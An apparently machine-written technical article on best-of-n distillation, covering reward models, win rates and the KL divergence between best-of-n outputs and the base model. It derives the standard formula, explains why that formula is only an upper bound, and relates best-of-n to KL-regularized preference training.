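# Best-of-n distillation: training human selection into a generator, and what the KL divergence from the base model measures

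## Selecting outputs and training on the selected ones

Best-of-n distillation trains a generative model, usually a language model, on outputs that a person or program has picked from among several. In the first step, best-of-n selection, the model produces n outputs for one request, and the person or program keeps the best. Distillation then trains the model until a single output from it is about as good, on average, as the one that selection would have kept. Researchers were applying best-of-n selection to language models by 2020, and by 2023 Meta was training its chat models on the selected outputs.

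### One prompt and eight replies

A language model asked "Why does bread go stale?" builds its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so asking again usually gives a different reply. Of eight replies, four might say that bread dries out, which is at most part of the reason. Two or three might explain in textbook terms that the starch recrystallizes. The other one or two might make the same point in words a child could follow, and a person who reads all eight keeps one of those.

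The developer stores the request with the kept reply, throws the other seven away, and does the same for thousands of other requests. The developer then uses the stored pairs for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each stored reply.

Selection changes which replies are kept but not the model, so a ninth reply would come from the same distribution as the first eight. Suppose the model gives the plain, correct reply in one draw out of five. Eight draws will then contain at least one such reply 83% of the time, and a person who always prefers it will keep it 83% of the time. Fine-tuning on the kept replies moves the model toward giving the plain reply in 83% of its first attempts, because the training data contain the selected mix of replies rather than the original one. Reaching that rate would make the other seven draws unnecessary.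 *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly aims to make the trained model's distribution match that of the best-of-n winner.

The trained model may not match the best-of-n distribution. One winner per request is far too little data to determine the distribution for that request, so the model has to learn what winners across many requests have in common. That may be only part of what the person was choosing for, or something slightly different.

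Training on the selected outputs saves computation. Selection at use takes about n times as much computation per answer as a single draw. Training does the search once and spreads that computation over all later answers, which is what "amortizing" means in this literature. With eight draws for each of 10,000 requests, the developer generates 80,000 outputs up front. Each later answer saves seven draws, so the savings match the initial sampling after about 11,400 answers. Including fine-tuning and the chooser's time raises that number. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that build samplers of a wanted behavior, distinguishes a sampler's "construction cost" from its "per-sample cost". It also scores how closely the sampler's successful outputs match the original model's own successful outputs, since an efficient sampler that has learned only one way of succeeding is a poor copy.

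Many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", which can mislead. Strictly, rejection sampling draws outputs until one passes a test. If only the plain reply passes, that takes five draws on average. Best-of-n always draws n outputs and keeps one, even when all n are bad.

### The base model, the selector and the reward model

The base model, also called the reference policy, is the generator before any selection or training on selected outputs. It has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. Every distance discussed below is measured from the base model, so choosing a different one changes the result.

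The selector, which ranks the outputs, can be a person, an automatic checker for questions with right or wrong answers, or a reward model trained to score outputs as people would. Developers also combine these. For its language model, *GLM-4.5* (2025) filtered sampled replies using correctness checks for questions with objective answers and reward models for subjective ones.

Reward models exist because people read slowly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on about 64,000 human comparisons. Labelers saw a Reddit post with two summaries and said which was better. A copy of the language model, fitted with an extra output that gives a single number r, then learned to give the preferred summary the higher number, by minimizing

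−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Only differences between scores carry meaning: a lead of one point corresponds to a predicted preference of about 73%.

A reward model that stands in for human judges can be fairly accurate overall and still be biased. On news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). But when a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the better version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time. A selector with that bias will choose some outputs for their length, and a model trained on them can be expected to learn to write longer outputs as well as better ones. OpenAI's *Measuring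 Goodhart's law* (2022) calls the reward model a "proxy objective" because it costs less to use than human judges but isn't the ultimate goal.

### Reward quantile, win rate and KL divergence

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or changing the scores in any other way that keeps their order, does not change which output is selected. Two measures based only on rank are therefore useful.

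The reward quantile of an output is the share of base-model outputs to the same prompt that the selector ranks at or below it. The win rate of a new model is how often its output is preferred to a base-model output for the same prompt. A tie counts as half a win, so any model scores 50% against itself.

In a simplified version of the bread example, the base model can give only three replies: "it dries out" half the time, the textbook explanation 30% of the time and the plain one 20%. The selector prefers the textbook explanation to "it dries out", and the plain explanation to both. "It dries out" is selected only if all eight draws produce it, which has probability 0.5 to the eighth power, or about 0.004. The plain explanation is selected whenever it appears among the eight draws.

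| Reply | Base probability | Reward quantile | Probability as winner of eight | ln(winner / base) | Winner probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It dries out" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.004 | −4.85 | −0.019 |
| Textbook | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.164 | −0.60 | −0.099 |
| Plain | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.832 | 1.43 | 1.187 |

A generator that had learned to reproduce the selection perfectly would produce the three replies with the probabilities in the fourth column. Its win rate against the base model would be 86%.

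The last column adds up to the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For each output it takes the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the base model's, and it averages these log-ratios over the outputs of the new model:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / base(y) ).

The sum here is 1.07 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Individual terms can be negative, as two in the table are, but the total cannot be negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

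Swapping the two models changes the KL divergence. In the same example, averaging over the base model's outputs instead gives 2.32 nats, more than twice as much. Half of those outputs are "it dries out", a reply the new model almost never produces. If the new model never produced it, this divergence would be infinite, while the first would stay finite. So KL(new ‖ base) is large when the new model often produces outputs that were rare under the base model, and KL(base ‖ new) is large when the new model rarely produces outputs that were common under the base model. Work on preference training mostly reports KL(new ‖ base), and a KL figure below without a named direction means that one. The direction also matters when training minimizes the divergence. Sessa and colleagues explain that one direction pushes the trained model to cover everything in the winners' distribution, while the other lets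 it concentrate on part of it.

### From a measuring device to a training method

The earliest work in this line had people choose among several outputs but did not train the generator directly on the chosen ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people pick the best of four continuations of a text and, for the stylistic tasks, trained a reward model on 5,000 such choices. It then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error toward outputs that score well, and used a KL constraint to keep the generator from drifting too far from its pretrained state.

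Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to test which automatic measures of summary quality could be optimized without making the summaries worse. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model, kept the one that a given measure ranked highest, and asked people to judge it. When they selected by ROUGE, an older score based on word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by the reward models. They called best-of-n an inefficient way to optimize but valued its simplicity.

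Best-of-n sampling proved a strong competitor to reinforcement learning in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). *WebGPT* trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, first by imitating human demonstrators. It then used the same reward model to improve on the imitation model in two ways. One method sampled 64 answers and kept the top-scored one, while the other trained the model with reinforcement learning and sampled a single answer. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time.

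These are win rates as defined above, with the imitation model as the base, but the comparison is uneven because the best-of-64 system used 64 times as much sampling per answer. It could visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits had been useful. Nakano and colleagues suggest other reasons for its advantage too. Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and best-of-n does not, and their reward model was trained mostly on imitation and best-of-n outputs, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 improved little on best-of-64 alone. The result is good evidence for selection, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage a model could keep after training, when it gets only one attempt.

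Meta also trained its chat models on the selected outputs. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers sampled K outputs for each prompt, used a reward model to select one, and fine-tuned on it. Up to the fourth of five successive versions, they used only this method to train on preferences; after that, they followed it with reinforcement learning. They estimated the possible gain in advance by plotting the highest and median rewards among N samples; the gap between the two widens as N grows. They sampled only from the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its selected outputs. For Llama 3, the developers usually sampled between 10 and 30 outputs per prompt, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

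Developers still fine-tune models on selected samples. *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes the practice as widely adopted, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports using it to build training data for logical reasoning, coding and agent tasks. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, a version already trained by reinforcement learning produced four candidate chains of reasoning per question. The developers filtered these for a correct final answer and on two other criteria, which left about a million examples. They then started again from the clean pretraining checkpoint and trained it on those examples. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by contrast, the final model learns from several specialist models by minimizing a KL divergence to them on its own outputs.

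In *Hy-Embodied*, the term "the base model" is ambiguous because one model generated the candidates and training started from another. The distance between the finished model and its starting checkpoint therefore includes both what the first model had learned by reinforcement and the effect of selecting among its outputs.

Even with a single, undisputed base model, it is hard to tell from a trained model's KL divergence how much selection it reflects. Stiennon and colleagues give a formula that calculates the divergence of best-of-n from n alone, provided that draws practically never tie, but working back from divergence to selection is harder. In the bread example, a model that always answers "it dries out" is 0.69 nats from the base model, farther than a perfect copy of best-of-four at 0.56 nats, even though it always gives the reply the selector likes least. The problem also arises outside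 toy cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, their reinforcement-learned models and best-of-n produced summaries of similar quality by human judgment, but the reinforcement-learned models had a larger KL divergence from the base.

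## Computing the KL divergence that best-of-n selection causes

If no two draws tie, the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n, not on the prompt, the length of the outputs or the selector's preferences, because ranks follow the same distribution for every generator.

### The formula when nothing ties

Suppose the base model has so many possible outputs that no single one has a noticeable probability, and the selector never scores two of them alike. The reward quantile u of a single draw is then uniform between 0 and 1: a tenth of all draws land in the bottom tenth of the ranking, and another tenth in the top tenth. The winner of n draws lies below a given quantile u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

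n·u^(n−1).

The quantile of a single draw has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output at quantile u. With n = 8, an output at the top of the ranking becomes eight times as likely, and one at the median becomes a sixteenth as likely. The factor never exceeds n, so if the base model gives a certain reply with probability 1 in 10,000, best-of-eight gives it with probability at most 8 in 10,000.

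The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which is ln n plus (n−1) times the winners' average of ln u. That average is −1/n, the value of the integral of ln u · n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. So

KL(winner ‖ base) = ln n − (n−1)/n.

Best-of-n's win rate against the base model is n/(n+1), because an output at quantile u beats a fresh base-model output with probability u, and the winner's average quantile is n/(n+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reach the same result without calculus in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If we draw n+1 outputs and assign n of them to best-of-n and one to the base model, each output is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1).

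| n | KL(winner ‖ base), nats | Win rate | KL(base ‖ winner), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.61 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 4.92 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 12.23 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 58.84 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 992.09 |

Doubling n adds ln 2 − 1/(2n) nats to the KL divergence, which is always less than ln 2, or about 0.69. Best-of-n therefore needs many draws to move far from the base model. The 2,048 draws per post that Stiennon and colleagues used correspond to 6.6 nats. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats, in tasks such as summarization, before true quality began to fall, and estimated that best-of-n would need around 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

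The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n−1)/n, which for large n is almost one nat less than ln n. A procedure that kept only outputs from the top 1/n of the distribution would have a divergence of exactly ln n. Best-of-n has a lower divergence because its winner can fall outside the top 1/n, which happens about 37% of the time for large n.

The discount matters when comparing best-of-n with rejection sampling in the strict sense, which draws until an output passes a test. If a share w of base-model outputs pass, Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is ln(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. An 80% win rate therefore requires w = 0.4 and gives a divergence of 0.92 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-four. So two generators can have the same win rate under the same selector but different divergences from the same base model. Rejection sampling needs fewer draws in this case, 2.5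 on average instead of four.

The last column of the table averages over the base model's outputs instead. The average of ln u for a single draw is −1, which gives

KL(base ‖ winner) = n − 1 − ln n.

This expression grows almost in proportion to n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, calls it "forward KL". For best-of-64 it is 59 nats, while the usual direction gives the 3.17 nats in the second column, so a reader who mistakes one for the other would greatly overestimate the change.

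### An equality that turned out to be an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote in 2020, without a derivation. OpenAI published it again in 2022 in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, with the condition that the distribution has "no point masses", meaning that no single output has positive probability. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit always violates that condition, if only slightly. Several later papers still treated the formula as exact when plotting reward against KL divergence.

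Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality with a coin. The base model outputs heads or tails with equal probability, and the selector prefers heads. Tails wins only if all n draws are tails, so best-of-n gives tails with probability 1/2^n. The divergence is

ln 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) is the entropy of a two-way choice. For n = 8 the result is 0.67 nats, where the formula gives 1.20. As n grows, the true value approaches ln 2 and never passes it, since a model that always says heads has only doubled the probability of heads. The formula keeps climbing and reaches 5.91 at n = 1000. The win rate stalls as well, at 75% rather than 99.9%, because half of the base model's own outputs are heads and tie.

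The excess at n = 1000 arises because the formula assumes the selector can rank the heads against one another, which it cannot do. About 500 of the 1,000 draws are heads, and the excess of 5.91 − 0.69 = 5.22 nats is the formula's value for best-of-500.

For outputs with positive probability, Beirami and colleagues derive the winner's distribution exactly. Let F(y) be the reward quantile of y, and let F⁻(y) be the share of base-model outputs that the selector ranks strictly below y. If different outputs always have different scores,

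winner(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Best-of-n selects y when all n draws rank at or below y and at least one is y. In the bread example, the textbook explanation has F = 0.8 and F⁻ = 0.5, which gives 0.8⁸ − 0.5⁸ = 0.164, as in the earlier table. The true divergence in that example was 1.07 nats, 0.13 below the formula's value.

Any error in the formula is an overestimate. If every draw came with a random number, and the selector chose between identical draws by taking the higher number, there would be no ties and the formula would be exact for the pair of text and number. Winners would tend to have high numbers, so part of the pair's divergence would come from the numbers. Discarding the numbers removes that part and leaves the divergence of the text alone.

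Mroueh turned this kind of reasoning into a general proof using the data processing inequality. Under this inequality, passing two random quantities through the same procedure cannot increase the KL divergence between them. He starts with random numbers drawn from an exponential distribution. The KL divergence between the largest of n such numbers and a single one is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n nats. An order-preserving function then turns the numbers into rewards, and a second step, possibly random, turns each reward into an output. Neither step can add divergence, so the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. The two are equal when outputs and rewards correspond one to one and the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function, which requires infinitely many possible outputs.

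The proof covers two cases that the earlier proof, from a first version of Beirami and colleagues' paper, did not. It applies to generators with continuous outputs, such as diffusion models for images. It also allows different outputs to have the same reward, provided that the same random procedure can turn rewards back into outputs for both the base model and the winner. Breaking ties at random meets this condition. The upper bound also holds when a person's scores vary from one reading to the next, because the variation serves the same purpose as the ticket.

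The same argument bounds other measures of distance. Mroueh gives a bound of (n−1)²/(2n−1) for the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change in probability. For total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of outputs, the bound simplifies to n^(−1/(n−1)) · (1 − 1/n). At n = 8 this is 0.65, so best-of-eight cannot raise or lower the share of replies with some property, such as containing a list, by more than 65 percentage points, whatever the selector prefers.

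Later papers have adopted the correction. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) both state the formula as an upper bound.

### Which tasks break the formula

Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1)·δ nats. The formula is therefore accurate when n²·δ is far below 1. With n = 16 and no output more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. If the most likely output instead has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound rises to 0.48 nats, which is too large to ignore when the formula gives 1.84 nats.

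Nobody can list all outputs of a language model to find δ, but a sharper version of the bound can be estimated from samples. It replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws are identical. A batch of n draws contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs in a batch. A developer who finds five identical pairs in 1,000 batches of 16 can estimate the error at no more than about 0.02 nats.

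The formula can be accurate even when this check fails. For a model with 1,000 equally likely outputs and n = 100, a batch contains about five identical pairs. The bound allows an error of 20 nats, which is too loose to be useful, but the actual error is about 0.0004 nats. Repeats cause large errors when the batch contains many copies of the winner. If the selector's favorite output has base probability ε, the error grows roughly like ln(nε) once nε is well above 1, because the true divergence cannot exceed ln(1/ε), its value for a model that always produces the favorite.

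Long free text is usually safe because any particular reply is very unlikely. Even if a model gives 90% probability to the most likely next token at every step, the most likely reply of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9^200, which is less than one in a billion. Length alone doesn't guarantee this, since at 99% per step the same reply has a probability of 13%. A long passage that the model recites almost word for word therefore behaves like a short answer. Sampling at a low temperature has the same effect because it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

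For short answers, multiple-choice labels and classifications, the formula quickly becomes inaccurate as n grows. Beirami and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, on four instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For prompts whose replies vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. They had picked the four prompts by hand, and in one of their two set-ups the selector preferred the replies with the highest probability under the base model, which makes ε as large as it can be. The test therefore illustrates the failure well but doesn't measure how common it is. They saw similar trends with a selector that preferred shorter replies.

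The formula can fail with automatic checkers even when no two outputs are alike. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in half of its attempts, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. The written solutions may all differ, but the scores divide them into only two kinds, so the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, as in the coin example. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the ceiling is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Counting repeats for such a task therefore requires treating outputs with equal scores as identical.

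The true divergence can also level off over a wide range of n and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues construct a model with five outputs, in which the top-ranked output has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, the selector almost always returns the second-ranked output, and the divergence is 1.4 nats. At n = 1000, it is only 1.8 nats. Once n exceeds about 10,000, the top-ranked output usually appears in the batch, and the divergence approaches ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Someone who measured the divergence only on the plateau could easily conclude that further draws made no difference.

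### Estimating the divergence from samples

Where the formula is too loose, the base model's probability for the winning output helps. A language model supplies this number as the product of its token probabilities, which have to come from the same temperature and other settings as the draws. Beirami and colleagues call the probability ε and propose the estimate

d(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [ ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] · ln( [1 − (1−ε)^n] / ε ).

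The estimate treats the observed winner as the selector's favorite among all possible outputs. A favorite with base probability ε appears in a batch of n with probability 1 − (1−ε)^n, and the second half of the expression is the favorite's exact contribution to the divergence. The first half applies the tie-free formula to all outputs ranked below the favorite. The figure to report is the average of d(ε) over the winners of many batches.

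In the bread example with eight draws, d is 1.13 when the plain explanation wins, 1.00 when the textbook one wins and 0.67 when "it dries out" wins. The average, weighted by how often each wins, is 1.10 nats, compared with a true value of 1.07 and 1.20 from the formula. A single batch can give an estimate that is too high or, like the 1.00, too low. The estimates vary most when a rare, highly ranked output appears in some batches but not others.

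Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the formula. They also prove that d(ε) is at least as large as the true divergence if ε belongs to the selector's real favorite. In practice nobody knows the real favorite, so the estimate uses the observed winner instead. The claim that the average is still an upper bound is a conjecture, supported by tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests.

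A cruder estimate, the average of ln([1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε) over the winners, is guaranteed to be at least the true divergence. When repeats are rare, it is too high by almost one nat. It gives 1.38 in the bread example, which is worse than the plain formula, but is nearly exact for the coin. Both the average and the formula are proven upper bounds, so a developer who has to certify that a system stays within some distance of its base model can compute both and use the smaller, with some allowance for sampling error.

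*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves a bound of this type for soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with the scores. The estimate is ln n minus the entropy of those probabilities, and on average it is at least as large as the true divergence. Computing it requires only the scores, not the base model's probabilities. Ordinary best-of-n is the limiting case in which the top-scoring draws get all the probability, and the estimate becomes ln(n/c), where c is the number of draws that share the top score. Without ties this is ln n, which is again almost a nat too high, so the result leaves the conjecture open.

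Phan and colleagues also computed exact divergences for a model with eight possible outputs, moving the high rewards from common outputs to rare ones while keeping everything else fixed. The divergence was much larger when the rare outputs had the high rewards. So when there are few possible outputs, the same amount of selection can produce very different distances from the base model, depending on how often the base model already produced the high-reward outputs.

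Blockwise best-of-n, which selects while the reply is still being generated, needs a different calculation. The selector compares n continuations of a fixed length and keeps one, and the model continues from it. Beirami and colleagues show that multiplying the formula by the expected number of blocks gives an upper bound on the divergence. Best-of-four on each of four blocks can reach 2.55 nats, about as much as best-of-34 on whole replies, though the model generates only four full replies' worth of text.

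### Comparing models and working back to n

Published figures usually average the divergence over many prompts. The upper bound also holds for this average, but the average can hide large differences between prompts. If half the prompts in a test set call for essays and half are coin-like questions, best-of-64 has an average divergence of about 1.93 nats, although no single prompt has a divergence close to that.

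Researchers usually estimate a reinforcement-learned model's KL divergence from the base model by sampling from the trained model, but they calculate the best-of-n divergence with the formula. Any error in the formula makes best-of-n look farther from the base model than it is, so comparisons between the two methods need some care. Stiennon and colleagues found that reinforcement-learned models were farther from the base model than best-of-n at equal reward. Their finding still holds, because correcting the error could only widen the difference.

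The formula is less reliable for inferring n from a measured divergence. Suppose a generator is a perfect copy of best-of-n for some unknown n, and its measured divergence is 1 nat. Solving the formula for n gives about 6.3 (the density n·u^(n−1) is also defined for fractional n). Because the formula is an upper bound, 6.3 is the smallest n that could have produced the measurement. On prompts with many repeats or ties, the true n could be far larger. For the coin, the divergences at n = 20 and n = 2,000 agree to four decimal places, and no measurement of distance could tell the two apart.

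## How best-of-n relates to KL-regularized preference training

In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the developer chooses a coefficient β instead of n. This coefficient sets how much extra reward the model must gain for each nat of divergence from the base model. Best-of-n solves the same kind of problem exactly if the reward is the logarithm of the reward quantile and β = 1/(n−1). For the raw scores of a reward model, the match is only approximate, and sometimes poor.

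### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, KL-regularized training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ base),

where E_π[r(y)] is the average reward of outputs drawn from π. With β = 0.1, a change that costs one more nat is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

The solution multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

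tilt(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This operation is exponential tilting. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(tilt(y)/base(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective cancels the base probabilities and leaves

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ base) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ tilt).

The term β ln Z is the same for every π. The divergence from the tilted distribution is zero when π equals it and positive otherwise, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum. If a model's objective value falls short of the optimum by g, its divergence from the tilted distribution is g/β nats.

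Many papers set a limit Δ on the divergence instead of choosing β. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, derive the same tilted solution for this constrained problem, with β set so that the divergence equals Δ. They apply the limit to each prompt separately, whereas Mroueh applies it to the average over prompts, so all prompts share one β.

With a single β, KL-regularized training moves the model farther from the base model on prompts where the scores vary more. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the tilted model's KL divergence from the base model is s²/(2β²) nats, so doubling s quadruples the divergence. Without ties, the divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n−1)/n nats on every prompt, however much the scores vary.

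### Best-of-n as training on the log quantile

Best-of-n also multiplies base probabilities by an increasing function of reward. Without repeated outputs or tied scores, the factor for an output at reward quantile u is n·u^(n−1), which can be rewritten as an exponential:

n·u^(n−1) = n · exp((n−1) · ln u).

The best-of-n distribution is an exponential tilting of the base distribution with reward ln u, β = 1/(n−1) and Z = 1/n. Sessa and colleagues derived this correspondence for BOND, their method of training a generator toward the best-of-n distribution.

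For n = 8, β is 1/7:

| Reward quantile u | Reward, ln u | ln u / β | Factor, 8u⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −16.12 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −4.85 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.74 | 3.83 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 7.46 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Best-of-eight has an average log quantile of −1/8 and a divergence of 1.20 nats, so its objective value is −0.125 − 1.20/7, or −0.297. At the same β, best-of-four reaches −0.341 and best-of-16 reaches −0.325. Best-of-16 has a higher average reward than best-of-eight, but the increase in its divergence penalty is larger than the gain in reward.

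Best-of-n solves a KL-regularized problem with the same reward, ln u, for every n. Only β changes with n, falling from 1/7 to 1/63 as n rises from 8 to 64, so choosing n amounts to choosing the strength of regularization. This is informative because the reward stays the same. Every distribution solves some KL-regularized problem, since one can always define the reward as the log-ratio of the new probability to the base probability.

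Because the reward depends only on rank, the size of the score differences has no effect on best-of-n. Suppose a reward model scores the three bread replies 0, 1 and 2, with the plain explanation highest. Tilting on those scores with β = 1 raises the probability of the plain explanation from 20% to 53%. If its score were 3 instead of 2, tilting would raise it to 75%. Best-of-eight selects it 83% of the time in both cases.

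The logarithm also makes the reward lopsided. Halving an output's quantile always lowers the reward by 0.69, whether the quantile drops from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01, while moving from 0.9 to the very top raises it by only 0.11. A model trained on this reward therefore gains more by avoiding bad outputs than by turning good outputs into excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this property and the dependence on rank alone make the reward harder to exploit than raw scores. Using ranks stops one extremely high score from dominating, but an output that the selector wrongly puts first still becomes eight times as likely under best-of-eight.

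When outputs repeat, the exact reward needs a correction. Write u⁻ for the share of base-model outputs ranked strictly below y. The reward that makes the correspondence exact is then

ln u + (1/(n−1)) · ln[ 1 + (u⁻/u) + (u⁻/u)² + … + (u⁻/u)^(n−1) ].

The added term lies between 0 and (ln n)/(n−1). In the bread example with n = 8, leaving it out would give the plain explanation a probability of 75% instead of 83%. The term also depends on n, so for short answers a larger n changes the reward as well as β. Sessa and colleagues found that the term made little difference for the summaries on which they tested BOND, and they dropped it.

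### The highest win rate for a given divergence

Beating the base model as often as possible calls for a slightly different reward, the quantile u. Without ties, a model's win rate is the average u of its outputs, so maximizing it under a limit on KL divergence is KL-regularized training with reward u. The solution multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where c = 1/β.

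Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove this result and use it to judge best-of-n. They assume that scores vary continuously, so that ties do not occur. The optimal model then has

win rate = [(c−1)·e^c + 1] / [c·(e^c − 1)]

and

KL = [(c−1)·e^c + 1] / (e^c − 1) − ln[(e^c − 1)/c].

Neither expression depends on the prompt. We choose the c that gives the optimum the same divergence as best-of-n, then compare their win rates.

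Best-of-two has a divergence of 0.193 nats and wins 66.7% of the time. At the same divergence, the optimal model has c ≈ 2.29 and wins 67.6% of the time. Best-of-two multiplies base probabilities by 2u, so outputs near the bottom of the ranking almost disappear and those at the top double. The optimal model multiplies the worst outputs by 0.26 and the best by 2.55. It draws 2.9% of its outputs from the bottom tenth of the ranking, compared with 1% for best-of-two, and 22.8% from the top tenth, compared with 19%. It is therefore the better choice when only wins count, even though it produces a few more terrible replies.

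Gui and colleagues report that the gap in win rate between the optimal model and best-of-n stays below one percentage point and is largest at n = 2. At n = 8, the optimal model wins 88.97% of the time and best-of-n wins 88.89%. They call best-of-n "essentially optimal" by this standard, which is justified as long as the same selector picks the winners and judges the win rate.

The theorem also partly answers the question of whether we can infer selection from divergence. A model 1.20 nats from its base can win at most about 89% of comparisons, however the developer trained it, so a small divergence rules out a high win rate. But a high win rate doesn't necessarily follow from a large divergence. The model that always answers "it dries out" is 0.69 nats from its base and wins 25% of comparisons, although the best model at that distance wins above 80%.

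### When the goal is a high average score

KL-regularized training usually maximizes the average score rather than the score's quantile or the logarithm of that quantile. How well best-of-n does by that standard depends on how the scores are distributed.

If scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-eight raises the average score by 1.42 standard deviations. Mroueh proves that when the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no model can raise the average by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations, where KL is the model's divergence from the base. For best-of-eight, whose divergence is 1.20 nats, that limit is 1.55. Exponential tilting reaches the limit for normal scores, and best-of-eight gets about 92% of the way there. By the identity above, best-of-eight is 0.20 nats from the tilted model with the same divergence from the base.

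A base model with few outputs and uneven scores can do much worse. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The tilted model and best-of-eight, compared at the same divergence of 1.02 nats, spend it differently:

| | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score | Average score |
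|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 |
| Best-of-eight | 10% | 56% | 34% | 0.37 |
| Tilted model | 30% | 15% | 56% | 0.49 |

Best-of-eight nearly triples the probability of the middle output, since that output usually ranks first when the best one is missing from the batch. But the middle output scores only slightly above the lowest, so the tilted model lowers its probability and raises that of the best output. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.48 nats. In this example, best-of-n comes close to the optimum only when n reaches about 50.

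*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* shows that, when scores never tie, best-of-n exactly matches the optimum of KL-regularized training on the raw scores if and only if the score is a constant plus a positive multiple of ln u, the log of the output's quantile. With finitely many outputs, even that reward leaves a small gap. For d equally likely outputs and n of at least 4, the divergence between the two distributions is about n/(8(n−2)d²) nats, which is less than 0.00002 for n = 10 and d = 100.

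Pass/fail checkers break the no-ties assumption, but for any single prompt and any n, some β makes the two methods agree exactly. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking changes how often the model passes but not the mix of passing outputs, and exponential tilting does the same. The matching β depends on the prompt's difficulty, so no single β reproduces best-of-eight across problems of mixed difficulty. For best-of-eight, the matching β is 0.18 if half of the base model's attempts pass and 0.47 if one in a hundred passes.

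### Long outputs

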